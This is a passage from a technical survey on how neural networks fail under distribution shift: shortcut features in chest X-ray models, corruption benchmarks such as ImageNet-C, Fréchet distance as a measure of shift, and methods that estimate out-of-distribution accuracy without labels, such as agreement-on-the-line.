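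Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which feature a network will rely on by treating learning as data compression. The learner picks the rule that minimizes the combined length of the rule's description and the list of corrections for the labels it gets wrong.

For example, a shortcut that is right 90% of the time needs about 0.47 bits of correction per label, while a core feature that is right 98% of the time needs about 0.14. If the rule for the core feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe, its total description, including corrections, becomes shorter once there are more than about 3,000 training examples. In the COVID-19 datasets, however, the collection each image came from always matched its diagnosis. The shortcut therefore needed no corrections, so adding images from the same two collections would not favor the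 core feature.

Kasetty and colleagues found that networks changed features in the predicted order on a partly artificial benchmark. Their theory also predicts that more data can do harm by making it worthwhile to learn a complicated but unreliable feature.

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) tested which features networks learn to use, with artificial features whose reliability and difficulty were exactly controlled. Each feature was a row of bits, and its value depended on whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions was odd. Longer rows were harder to learn. With two competing features and at least 80,000 training examples, both simple networks and small transformers learned to use the better one.

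The networks did worse when there were more shortcuts. Paren combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with a harder one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, the networks got about 99.9% of the training examples right, but generally failed to learn the harder feature once it was 10 bits or longer. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the simple networks improved, but the transformers often did worse.

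*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of availability for real images, but finds that the measure rises with a feature's correlation with the label and can miss a shortcut the network learns after another one. All of these methods also need a list of candidate features. Nobody has a complete list for an X-ray, so the theories are better at explaining why a network relied on a known shortcut than at predicting which unknown one it will rely on.

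### Calculating the loss from a known shortcut

Once we know the shortcut, we can calculate its effect. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time when the shortcut agrees with the label and 60% of the time when it does not. If they agree in a share q of cases, then

accuracy = q × 98% + (1 − q) × 60%.

The table compares this model with one that ignores the shortcut and is right 90% of the time throughout.

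| Agreement between shortcut and label | Model that uses the shortcut | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (training data) | 94.2% | 90% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 90% |
| 10% | 63.8% | 90% |

On held-out data from the training source, the model that uses the shortcut scores 4.2 points higher. It does worse than the other model when agreement falls below (90 − 60) / (98 − 60), or about 79%. Models that use a shortcut to different degrees could therefore lie along a line on which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, perhaps like the one Salaudeen and colleagues found on a large subset of X-rays.

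The calculation assumes that the two accuracies, 98% and 60%, stay the same in the new setting. Blurrier images could lower both. If the 60% accuracy fell to 50%, the model would score 54.8% at 10% agreement, 9 points less than predicted. Neither accuracy would apply to a hospital that uses no markers.

Accuracy on conflicting cases can also be hard to measure. With 90% agreement, a test set of 1,000 images contains only 100 conflicts, so the 60% accuracy on them has a standard error of about 5 points, and the prediction for 10% agreement has a standard error of about 4.4 points. With 99% agreement, there would be ten conflicts and a standard error of 15 points for the accuracy on them. The COVID-19 datasets contained no images in which the collection and the diagnosis conflicted, so this accuracy could not have been measured on their held-out data.

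### Provenance shift and a stress test

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) studied models that use a document's source as a shortcut. They define provenance shift as a change in the relation between the source of the data and the label, while the sources themselves stay the same. For instance, a clinic might at first supply notes mainly from patients it suspects of drug abuse, and later from all its patients. A model that had learned to recognise the clinic's notes would then predict drug abuse too often.

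The parameter α measures the shift as the rate of positive labels in one source divided by the rate in the other. The models were trained at log α = −0.6, where the rates were about 20% and 80%, so guessing from the source alone would give the right label 80% of the time. At log α = 0.6 the rates are reversed, and the same guess is right only 20% of the time. Log α ranged from −1 to 1 across the test sets, and the overall proportions of labels and sources were kept equal.

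The three main datasets were all text: clinical notes labelled for drug abuse, hospital records labelled for death, and online posts labelled for hate speech. Tan and colleagues trained five models on each, with different random seeds, and recorded worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst.

ID worst-group accuracy did not predict OOD worst-group accuracy. Models with similar ID values had widely scattered OOD values. But OOD worst-group accuracy was close to linear in the shift parameter, with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on the three datasets.

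The first result is weaker evidence against accuracy on the line than it may seem, because five runs of one training method cover a much narrower range of in-distribution performance than the hundreds of models that Miller and colleagues compared. The result is closer to D'Amour and colleagues' finding that random seeds matter more outside the training distribution than within it.

The second result is roughly what the mixture calculation suggests. As log α goes from −1 to 1, the share of cases in which the source indicates the right label falls from 91% to 9%. The fall is a gentle S-curve, which a straight line fits with an R² of about 0.99. Ordinary accuracy should therefore be nearly linear in log α if accuracy on agreeing cases and accuracy on conflicting cases each stay fixed. Worst-group accuracy need not follow exactly the same pattern.

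However, Tan and colleagues made all their test sets by sampling from the same datasets in different proportions. This largely guarantees that accuracy on each kind of case stays fixed, so we can't infer from the good fit whether that accuracy would stay fixed when a real clinic changes its practice.

They recommend a stress test before deployment:

1. Collect labelled examples and record the source of each.
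2. Sample test sets from them with many values of α, keeping the overall proportions of labels and sources fixed.
3. Run the finished model on every test set and fit a line to its performance.
4. After deployment, track α in newly labelled data and use the line to estimate current performance.

A steep line indicates that the model depends on the source, which developers could not tell from its in-distribution score. Tan and colleagues advise testing shifts in both directions, since the pattern may differ. Their toolkit currently handles two sources and two labels, and developers must already suspect that the source is a shortcut.

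If the line is steep, a simple remedy is to balance the training data so that both sources have the same rate of positive labels. Discarding examples to do this raised average OOD worst-group accuracy from 57% to 65%, while fifteen more elaborate methods averaged between 56% and 62%. Zech and colleagues also found no significant gap between internal and external scores when both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate.

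The agreement rate is a better candidate for a load than a general distance between two datasets, because it measures the particular change that affects the model. People can also measure it without running the network, though they need labels, or at least the disease rate in each source.

### Finding shortcuts before deployment

Nobody appears to have measured how often developers find shortcuts before they deploy a model. The known cases are a poor guide because they exclude shortcuts that no one has found.

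The COVID-19 detectors show that developers can miss faults in their models. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where DeGrave and colleagues worked, at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals. It is unclear whether the hospitals used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, because most doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

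Developers can also check the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset that computer scientists assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

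One of the three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive Spanish images in the study by DeGrave and colleagues, who combined them with negative images from another collection. The combined dataset contained shortcuts. A finding of no shortcuts therefore applies only to the shortcuts tested and to the dataset in the form tested.

### Large pretrained models

Recent studies report shortcuts in large pretrained models too. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. The study attached 17 small classifiers to different stages of the model's image network and found signs of shortcut learning at different depths. It also cites earlier work in which six models based on CLIP did better on X-rays with chest drains than on those without.

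Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can identify many patients with the condition by the drain. An emergency department needs to find patients who have not been treated yet, and a model that relies on drains may miss them, a danger Zech and colleagues had already described. Drains are standard treatment, so the model could still score well at many new hospitals.

Other studies edit the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did. *RoentMod* (2025) modifies real X-rays with a generative model, and its results indicate that leading models trained to detect many conditions at once may use shortcuts. One possible shortcut is to infer one condition from another that often accompanies it.

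Models that answer written questions about an image can also take shortcuts by relying on clues in the wording. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that their accuracy on medical benchmarks therefore overstates how well they interpret images. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports that models' answers can stay the same after the visible sign of disease is erased.

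## Shifts of measured size: can loss of accuracy be plotted against a load?

A fatigue curve has stress on one axis, which engineers can measure before a part breaks. For a network, the equivalent load could be how often a known shortcut fails, but most shifts cannot be reduced to the failure of one known shortcut. A more general load could be the strength of an artificial corruption, which an experimenter sets, or a statistical distance between the old and new data, which researchers can calculate from the inputs.

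### ImageNet-C and its severity levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test with an adjustable load. They corrupted the ImageNet validation images by computer in 15 ways, grouped into noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", giving 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. They ask researchers not to train on the same corruptions.

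A network's score for one corruption is its corruption error:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

where E₁ to E₅ are the error rates at the five levels. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. Suppose AlexNet's error rates sum to 400%. A network with error rates of 30%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90% then has a corruption error of 280/400 = 70%, but so does a network with an error rate of 56% at every level. The score therefore loses the shape of the curve, which is what an engineer would want to see.

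ResNet-50's average corruption error was 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but ResNet-50 was also more accurate on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich first subtracted each network's clean error, ResNet-50 scored 105%, meaning it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. They concluded that networks had improved on corrupted images mainly because they had improved on all images, which is consistent with the lines that Miller and colleagues later found.

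*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of steering image models, gives results for CLIP at each level. Gaussian noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from level 3 upward. Shot noise, which occurs because light arrives in discrete particles, did so from level 4. The benchmark leaves out level 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object.

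### Steep falls beyond a mild shift

In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (2023), Li, Hong and colleagues examined what a network's accuracy at one level of noise implies about its accuracy at the next. They added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps, with a standard deviation of 0.08 at level 1 and 0.8 at level 10, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with level 1 noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed to help with new data, including Mixup, which trains on blends of images. For each method, they took the networks that did best at level 4 and tested them at levels 5 and 6.

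| Network and training | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

The small network with ordinary training lost 30 points of accuracy between levels 4 and 5, although level 5 has only 25% more noise. The problem is that the steepness of this drop differs between networks and cannot be judged from accuracy at level 4. Steepness alone would be acceptable, since fatigue curves are steep too. ResNet-50 with ordinary training was 4 points ahead of the small Mixup network at level 4, tied with it at level 5, and 14 points behind at level 6. Always choosing Mixup would not solve this, because it helped the small network and hurt the large one.

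Saliency maps for a few digits suggest that one network held up better under strong noise because it relied more on the overall shape, while a network with ordinary training relied on small local details, which noise easily destroys.

Training on strongly shifted data sometimes protected networks against all milder shifts, but in other cases it helped little or lowered accuracy on the milder ones. Pretraining did not reliably protect networks either. CLIP models adapted to a new task often had excellent ID accuracy, but a mild shift of a kind that was rare in their pretraining data could lower their accuracy more than it lowered the accuracy of networks trained from scratch.

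### Severity across different corruptions

The levels of ImageNet-C rank the severity of one kind of corruption, but they do not make level 3 fog equivalent to level 3 blur. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models with 42 corruptions at three severities each, and with seven changes that are either on or off. The main results are averages over nine of the models. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, a severe reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. A light glass blur, which swaps nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1 points, although the picture looks much less damaged. Flipping the picture vertically, which has no severity level, did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest setting.

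The loss of accuracy also depends on how much the task relies on the picture. Removing the picture lowered the models' scores by 44 to 51 points on MMBench, but by only 7 to 17 points on MMMU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench and 1.4 on MMMU-Pro.

Different corruptions can be put on a common scale by measuring how much each one changes what a person can see in the image. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, used a continuous scale of this kind, from the original image to the loss of everything visible in it. They found weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed and a larger gap between networks and people than earlier work had reported. However, their scale is based on human vision, and the glass blur result suggests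 that a corruption can lower a network's accuracy for reasons the scale doesn't measure.

### Similarity to the training images

Developers usually augment training images by changing them at random, such as by shifting them or altering their colours. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that a network does better on corruptions that resemble its augmentations. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph produces an image that looks like motion blur. Networks trained on such overlays did better on motion blur, although no training image contained it.

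To measure the resemblance, they recorded how each change to an image altered a network's internal features, averaged over 100 images. They calculated the distance from each corruption's average effect to that of the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. Across 512 combinations of augmentations, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions.

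It matters that they used the closest augmentation rather than the average one. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (stray bright or dark pixels) and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in training shrank, the distance between the training and test averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero, so a few relevant training examples were enough to keep it low. Two datasets can therefore be far apart on average without raising the network's error much.

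If a method succeeds because its augmentations resemble the test corruptions, it should help less on corruptions that do not resemble them. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, while keeping an ordinary network's average error about the same as on ImageNet-C.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on new corruptions (points) |
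|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

AugMix, which layers many different changes, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, performed equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix kept more than half of its advantage, while Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of it.

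The load from a given corruption therefore depends on the training data. Recent models learn from huge collections of web images, which already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most of the ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer a distribution shift for these models. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures, and models did much worse on these. The new images were also further from LAION, a large collection of web images, with a Fréchet distance of about 70 compared with 40 for ImageNet-C.

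Each distortion has five intensities, which the researchers tuned so that accuracy would fall gradually and either people or a standard network would be reduced to guessing at the highest intensity. This is sensible for comparing models, but the smooth decline is partly a result of the tuning, and a scale set by looking at failures is not an independent measure of load.

### Fréchet distance as the load

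The Fréchet distance requires no severity dial and no labels for the new data. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, used it to predict a classifier's accuracy on a new dataset. They passed the training images and the new images through the classifier and took the values from its second-to-last layer as features. The distance compares the average feature values μ and their covariances Σ:

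FD = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

Deng and Zheng needed many labelled datasets to relate the distance to accuracy, so they made their own. They cut the objects out of a labelled set of images, pasted them onto random backgrounds, and applied three of six possible changes, such as rotation or altered brightness. This gave 3,000 datasets of digits and 1,600 of everyday objects. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy across these datasets was about −0.91.

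They then fitted a straight line to the artificial datasets and used it to predict accuracy on five real ones. They also trained a small neural network that took the distance, the feature averages and a summary of the covariances as inputs.

| Real dataset | True accuracy | Predicted from distance | Predicted by neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
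| Pascal | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The line made its second-largest error on Caltech, where it predicted the lowest accuracy of the three object datasets, although the true accuracy was the highest. Caltech pictures mostly show one prominent object on a plain background, which makes them very different from the cluttered training photographs but also easy to classify. The neural network did better because it could use how the images differed as well as how much.

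Deng and Zheng say their method assumes the artificial changes can approximate the real ones. If the new dataset contained entirely different classes, the method would still produce an estimate, but it would be wrong. The correlation of −0.91 shows that distance tracks accuracy closely among altered copies of one set of images, but five real datasets are too few to show how closely it does so elsewhere.

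### Radio interference, AI-written text and genres

Three studies from 2026 tested related ideas in specific fields. Baweja (2026), in *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, simulated 13 detectors of interference with satellite navigation. The interference included jamming, which drowns out the signal, and spoofing, which imitates it. The load was the reduction in the interference's strength, because weaker interference is harder to detect. The detectors' AUC fell by an average of 0.002 when the interference had 80% of its original strength, 0.010 at 60%, 0.019 at 40% and 0.064 at 20%.

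Accuracy loss tended to grow with the load in 42 of 52 combinations of detector and interference type. Baweja calls this "a trend rather than a law" and notes that the exceptions were detectors that had done little better than chance to begin with.

Baweja also tried to predict each detector's average AUC loss from its ID results alone, such as how much its scores for normal and disturbed signals overlapped. The prediction had an R² of 0.47 for a detector left out of the fit and 0.46 for a type of interference left out. Its typical error was 0.028, larger than the average loss of 0.024, so it is more useful for finding fragile detectors than for estimating how much AUC a detector will lose.

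On field recordings from a jamming test, R² was only 0.11 for an unseen detector, and the prediction was worse than guessing the average for an unseen type of attack. In another set of recordings, the relationship with load was reversed, and detectors calibrated on a weak spoofer did worse as its power increased, because a strong false signal looked healthier than the real one. At the highest power, their AUC was below 0.5.

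In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained each detector of AI-written text on human sentences and sentences from one language model, then tested it on sentences from another. For example, a detector trained on sentences from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of those from gpt-oss-120b. They measured how close two language models were by how often a simple classifier confused their sentences, much as Ben-David and colleagues estimated the divergence between datasets.

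Across pairs of language models, closeness correlated with cross-model detection at r = 0.755. But five models make only ten pairs, and the pairs are not independent because each model appears in four of them. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.24 to 0.94. Ren and colleagues call the analysis noisy and suggestive. In a two-dimensional plot, sentences from GPT 5.5 overlapped with those from Gemini 3 and Llama, yet detectors trained on GPT 5.5 did poorly on text from other models.

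They also found that a detector trained on scientific abstracts from 2010 correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from that year and 73.4% of those from 2020. Years are easy to count in advance, but a new language model can suddenly reduce a detector's accuracy. Soon after the release of GPT 5.4 in March 2026, the commercial detector Pangram flagged only 34% of the model's abstracts as fully or partly AI-written, though it had been nearly perfect on those from older models.

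Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, trained BERT on fiction to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested it on four other genres and sorted the examples in each by their distance from the average fiction example. Error grew with distance for government documents, telephone conversations and articles from the magazine *Slate*, but only fluctuated for travel writing. On a separate dataset, which they treated as a larger shift, error fell, rose and fell again as distance increased.

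### Why equal distances can cause unequal losses

An example shows why a distance between inputs cannot determine the loss of accuracy. Suppose a classifier receives two independent features, A and B, and half of the examples are positive. A averages 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. B is unrelated to the label. The classifier ignores B and predicts "positive" whenever A is above 0, so it is right 84% of the time.

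| Change in the new data | Fréchet distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% |
| B rises by 1 for every example | 1 | 84% |
| A rises by 1 for every example | 1 | 74% |
| The class averages of A move apart, to 2.2 and −2.2 | 1 | 99% |
| The classes swap places on A | 0 | 16% |

When A rises by 1, the classifier gets 98% of positive examples right but only 50% of negative ones, for an average of 74%. When the classes move apart, A's overall average stays at 0 but its standard deviation grows from 1.41 to 2.41, which also gives a distance of 1. This case is like the Caltech pictures, which were far from the training data but easier to classify. When the classes swap places, the inputs have the same overall distribution as before, so no measure of distance between input distributions can detect the change.

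The problem with B would disappear if distance were measured only in features that the classifier uses. Deng and Zheng partly did this by taking features from the classifier itself. But a distance has no sign, so it would still be the same whether A rises by 1 or the classes move apart.

Deng, Lin and colleagues trained BERT to recognise paraphrases, then rotated 256 of the 768 numbers that represent a sentence before its last layer. They chose either the numbers that mattered most to the final classifier or those that mattered least. The two choices gave differently shaped error curves as the angle increased, so the angle alone did not determine the error.

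They also proved a related result for a simplified one-layer transformer, whose error depends on how each new feature lines up with all the training features. Even if the new features span exactly the same space as the old ones, so that the distance between the two spaces is zero, the model can do no better than guessing on an input that points in the direction of the average of all the training features. For that input, the model gives every feature in its prompt equal attention.

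A measure based on the model's answers, such as its confidence or its agreement with other models, can help separate some cases with the same measured distance. It would still miss the swapped classes, because the model receives the same inputs and gives the same answers.

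## Predicting accuracy in a new setting without labels

Suppose a hospital has thousands of images from a new scanner but no diagnoses for them yet. It can still run its network on the images and record the network's confidence in each answer and how often those answers match other networks' answers. Researchers have used both measures to estimate accuracy.

### Estimates from confidence

A classifier usually gives each label a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. If it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level, it is calibrated, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. But networks are often overconfident, and a network calibrated on old data seldom stays calibrated on new data.

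Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, therefore use only the change in confidence:

OOD accuracy ≈ ID accuracy − (average ID confidence − average OOD confidence).

The difference of confidences method estimates accuracy on new images by subtracting the drop in a network's average confidence from its ID accuracy. If a network has 90% ID accuracy and its average confidence falls from 94% on the old images to 86% on the new ones, the estimate is 82%. The estimate is exact if the network is equally overconfident on both sets of images, here by 4 points.

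They tested the method on natural shifts with 12 ImageNet networks. Assuming no loss of accuracy gave an average error of 23 points, average confidence alone gave 9.2, and the formula gave 7.2. The error fell to 5.0 when they first used artificially corrupted images to fit a line between the change in confidence and the loss of accuracy. The Fréchet distance matched this fitted version when the test images were also artificially corrupted, with an error of 3.9 points for both. On natural shifts, it did worse than average confidence.

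All the methods failed on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy there was 87 points lower, and the fitted version's predictions were off by 39 points on average.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead, in a method they call average thresholded confidence:

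1. Measure the network's accuracy on labelled ID images, say 90%.
2. Find the confidence that 90% of those images exceed, say 0.7.
3. Count the new images with confidence above 0.7. If 78% of them exceed it, the estimate is 78%.

The estimate is correct as long as there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, so the images above the threshold need not be the ones the network gets right. Garg and colleagues proved that this balance holds in a toy problem where a classifier partly relies on a shortcut and only the shortcut's agreement with the label changes. If the range of the reliable feature also shrinks, the method can overestimate accuracy.

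For natural shifts from ImageNet, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the difference of confidences. The error was much larger when the new images showed unfamiliar members of a familiar class, as when a network that learned "dog" from terriers is tested on greyhounds. For 17 classes of living things, the error was 4.2 points with familiar members and 11.4 with unfamiliar ones. For 26 classes of non-living things, it rose from 10.3 to 18.3.

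### Agreement on the line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) estimated the line relating ID accuracy to OOD accuracy without OOD labels. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, which requires only their predictions. When the networks' ID and OOD accuracies lay close to a line on the probit scale, the ID and OOD agreement rates of pairs of networks did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies did not lie on a line, neither did the agreement rates.

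An operator can use this as follows:

1. Run several networks on the old and new data.
2. For each pair, calculate the share of examples on which they agree, separately for the old and new data.
3. Convert the agreement rates to probits and fit a line.
4. Check that the points lie close to the line. Baek and colleagues counted an R² of at least 0.95 as a strong fit.
5. Apply the slope and offset to each network's ID accuracy, also in probits, and convert the result back to a percentage.

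Suppose networks A, B and C have ID accuracies of 90%, 92% and 94%.

| Pair | ID agreement | OOD agreement | ID probit | OOD probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 77.0% | 1.17 | 0.74 |
| A and C | 90% | 79.5% | 1.28 | 0.83 |
| B and C | 93% | 83.7% | 1.48 | 0.98 |

The fitted line has a slope of 0.8 and an offset of −0.2. Network C's ID accuracy of 94% is 1.555 in probits, so its estimated OOD probit is 0.8 × 1.555 − 0.2 = 1.04, which corresponds to an accuracy of 85.2%. The estimates for A and B are 79.5% and 82.2%. Three pairs are too few to check whether the relation is linear.

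The next table gives the lines that Baek and colleagues fitted to real networks.

| New data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Offset, accuracy | Offset, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
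| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Tumour slides | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

The agreement line for CIFAR-10.1 predicts an accuracy of 85.5% from VGG's original 93.0%, close to the 84.9% that Recht and colleagues measured. The match is worse for CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line predicts 87.6% for a network with 95% ID accuracy, but the accuracy line gives 83.5%. The agreement line's R² is 0.996, so a good fit does not rule out an error of this size.

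Baek and colleagues also developed a version that uses each network's own agreement with the others on the new data. If a network agrees with the others less than expected from the line, this version lowers its estimated accuracy. The table compares this version with other methods by average error in percentage points. Plain agreement means using the OOD agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate.

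| New data | Agreement on the line | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 6.70 |
| Fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 3.47 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 8.99 |
| Tumour slides | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife cameras | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 7.35 |

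Thresholded confidence is nearly as accurate as agreement on the line on most of the shifts with a line, and better on ImageNet-V2, but it does poorly for weak networks. The main advantage of agreement on the line is the check in step 4, which the confidence methods lack. On the tumour slides and wildlife photographs, where its errors were about 5 points, the low R² would have been an advance warning.

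Someone with only one network can save copies of it during training and compare those. Accuracy estimates made this way from a single ResNet were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

### Why the slopes match

Models can show accuracy on the line without showing agreement on the line. In the fog test, random forests, nearest neighbours and other older methods had accuracies on the same line as the neural networks, but their agreement rates followed lines with different slopes and offsets. Baek and colleagues concluded that the match between the accuracy and agreement lines is specific to neural networks, but did not explain it. Lee and colleagues proved for random-feature models that the lines for error and disagreement can have the same slope, but found that their offsets can differ.

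The match holds only if the networks make different enough errors. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% but the networks all make the same new mistakes, they will still agree almost as often as before. The agreement line will stay close to the diagonal, and the accuracy estimate will be too high.

This is a particular danger with foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then fine-tune (train a little further) for a specific task. Fine-tuned copies of one model start from the same weights and may end up with similar ones. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* tested three ways to make the copies differ: starting the last layer from different random weights, shuffling the order of the training data, and training each copy on a different random 10% of the data.

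The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 76% for a true accuracy of 80% counts as an error of 5%. The image model is CLIP with a newly trained last layer, and the text models are versions of GPT-2 and OPT.

| What differs between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
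| Starting weights of last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Only different starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, the copies agreed too often on the new data. The successful CLIP classifiers were linear models on top of fixed CLIP features, so the match is not limited to networks trained in full. The features matter too, because Baek and colleagues found no match for linear models that worked directly on pixels.

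Different language models can also be combined. Fine-tuned versions of Llama, GPT and OPT models lay on a single accuracy line, and their agreement line matched it. With this mixture, the method's error was 3.6% on both the Amazon and Reddit questions, compared with 7% to 9% for the difference of confidences and 19% to 24% for thresholded confidence. Results on images were more mixed. The method's error on satellite images was 14.3%, compared with 8.8% for the difference of confidences, and thresholded confidence was better on ImageNet-V2. These comparisons leave out shifts where the agreement rates had an R² of 0.95 or less. The method also failed for pretrained models without any fine-tuning, and the study did not test it on long written answers.

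### Natural shifts and shared errors

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods of this kind on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. Most of the methods ranked performance well under artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often, but generally failed under natural shifts such as new camera locations, backgrounds or groups of people. The small errors on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1 are therefore a poor guide to the errors to expect at a new hospital.

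*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes such failures to methods that take all their evidence from the model under test, whose predictions are themselves biased by the shift. It adds a foundation model as an outside reference. But an outside model can make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 language models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

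p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two classifiers each have a 10% error rate, both are wrong on 1% of inputs if their errors are independent, 4.2% if the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.36, and 3.3% if ρ is 0.26. For one type of classifier that read models' internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 within families of models and 0.26 between them. Pairing models from different families lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier the rate rose slightly.

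Gorbett and colleagues also give a lower bound on shared errors that requires no labels. They ask each model about pairs of claims such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", exactly one of which is true. If both models accept both claims, they share an error on the false one. The bound doesn't count cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without labels these look the same as correct answers.

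Shared errors most affect plain agreement, which counts predictions as correct when the models agree. Agreement-on-the-line can tolerate some shared errors, as long as agreement falls along with accuracy on the new data.

### Two winters with the same inputs

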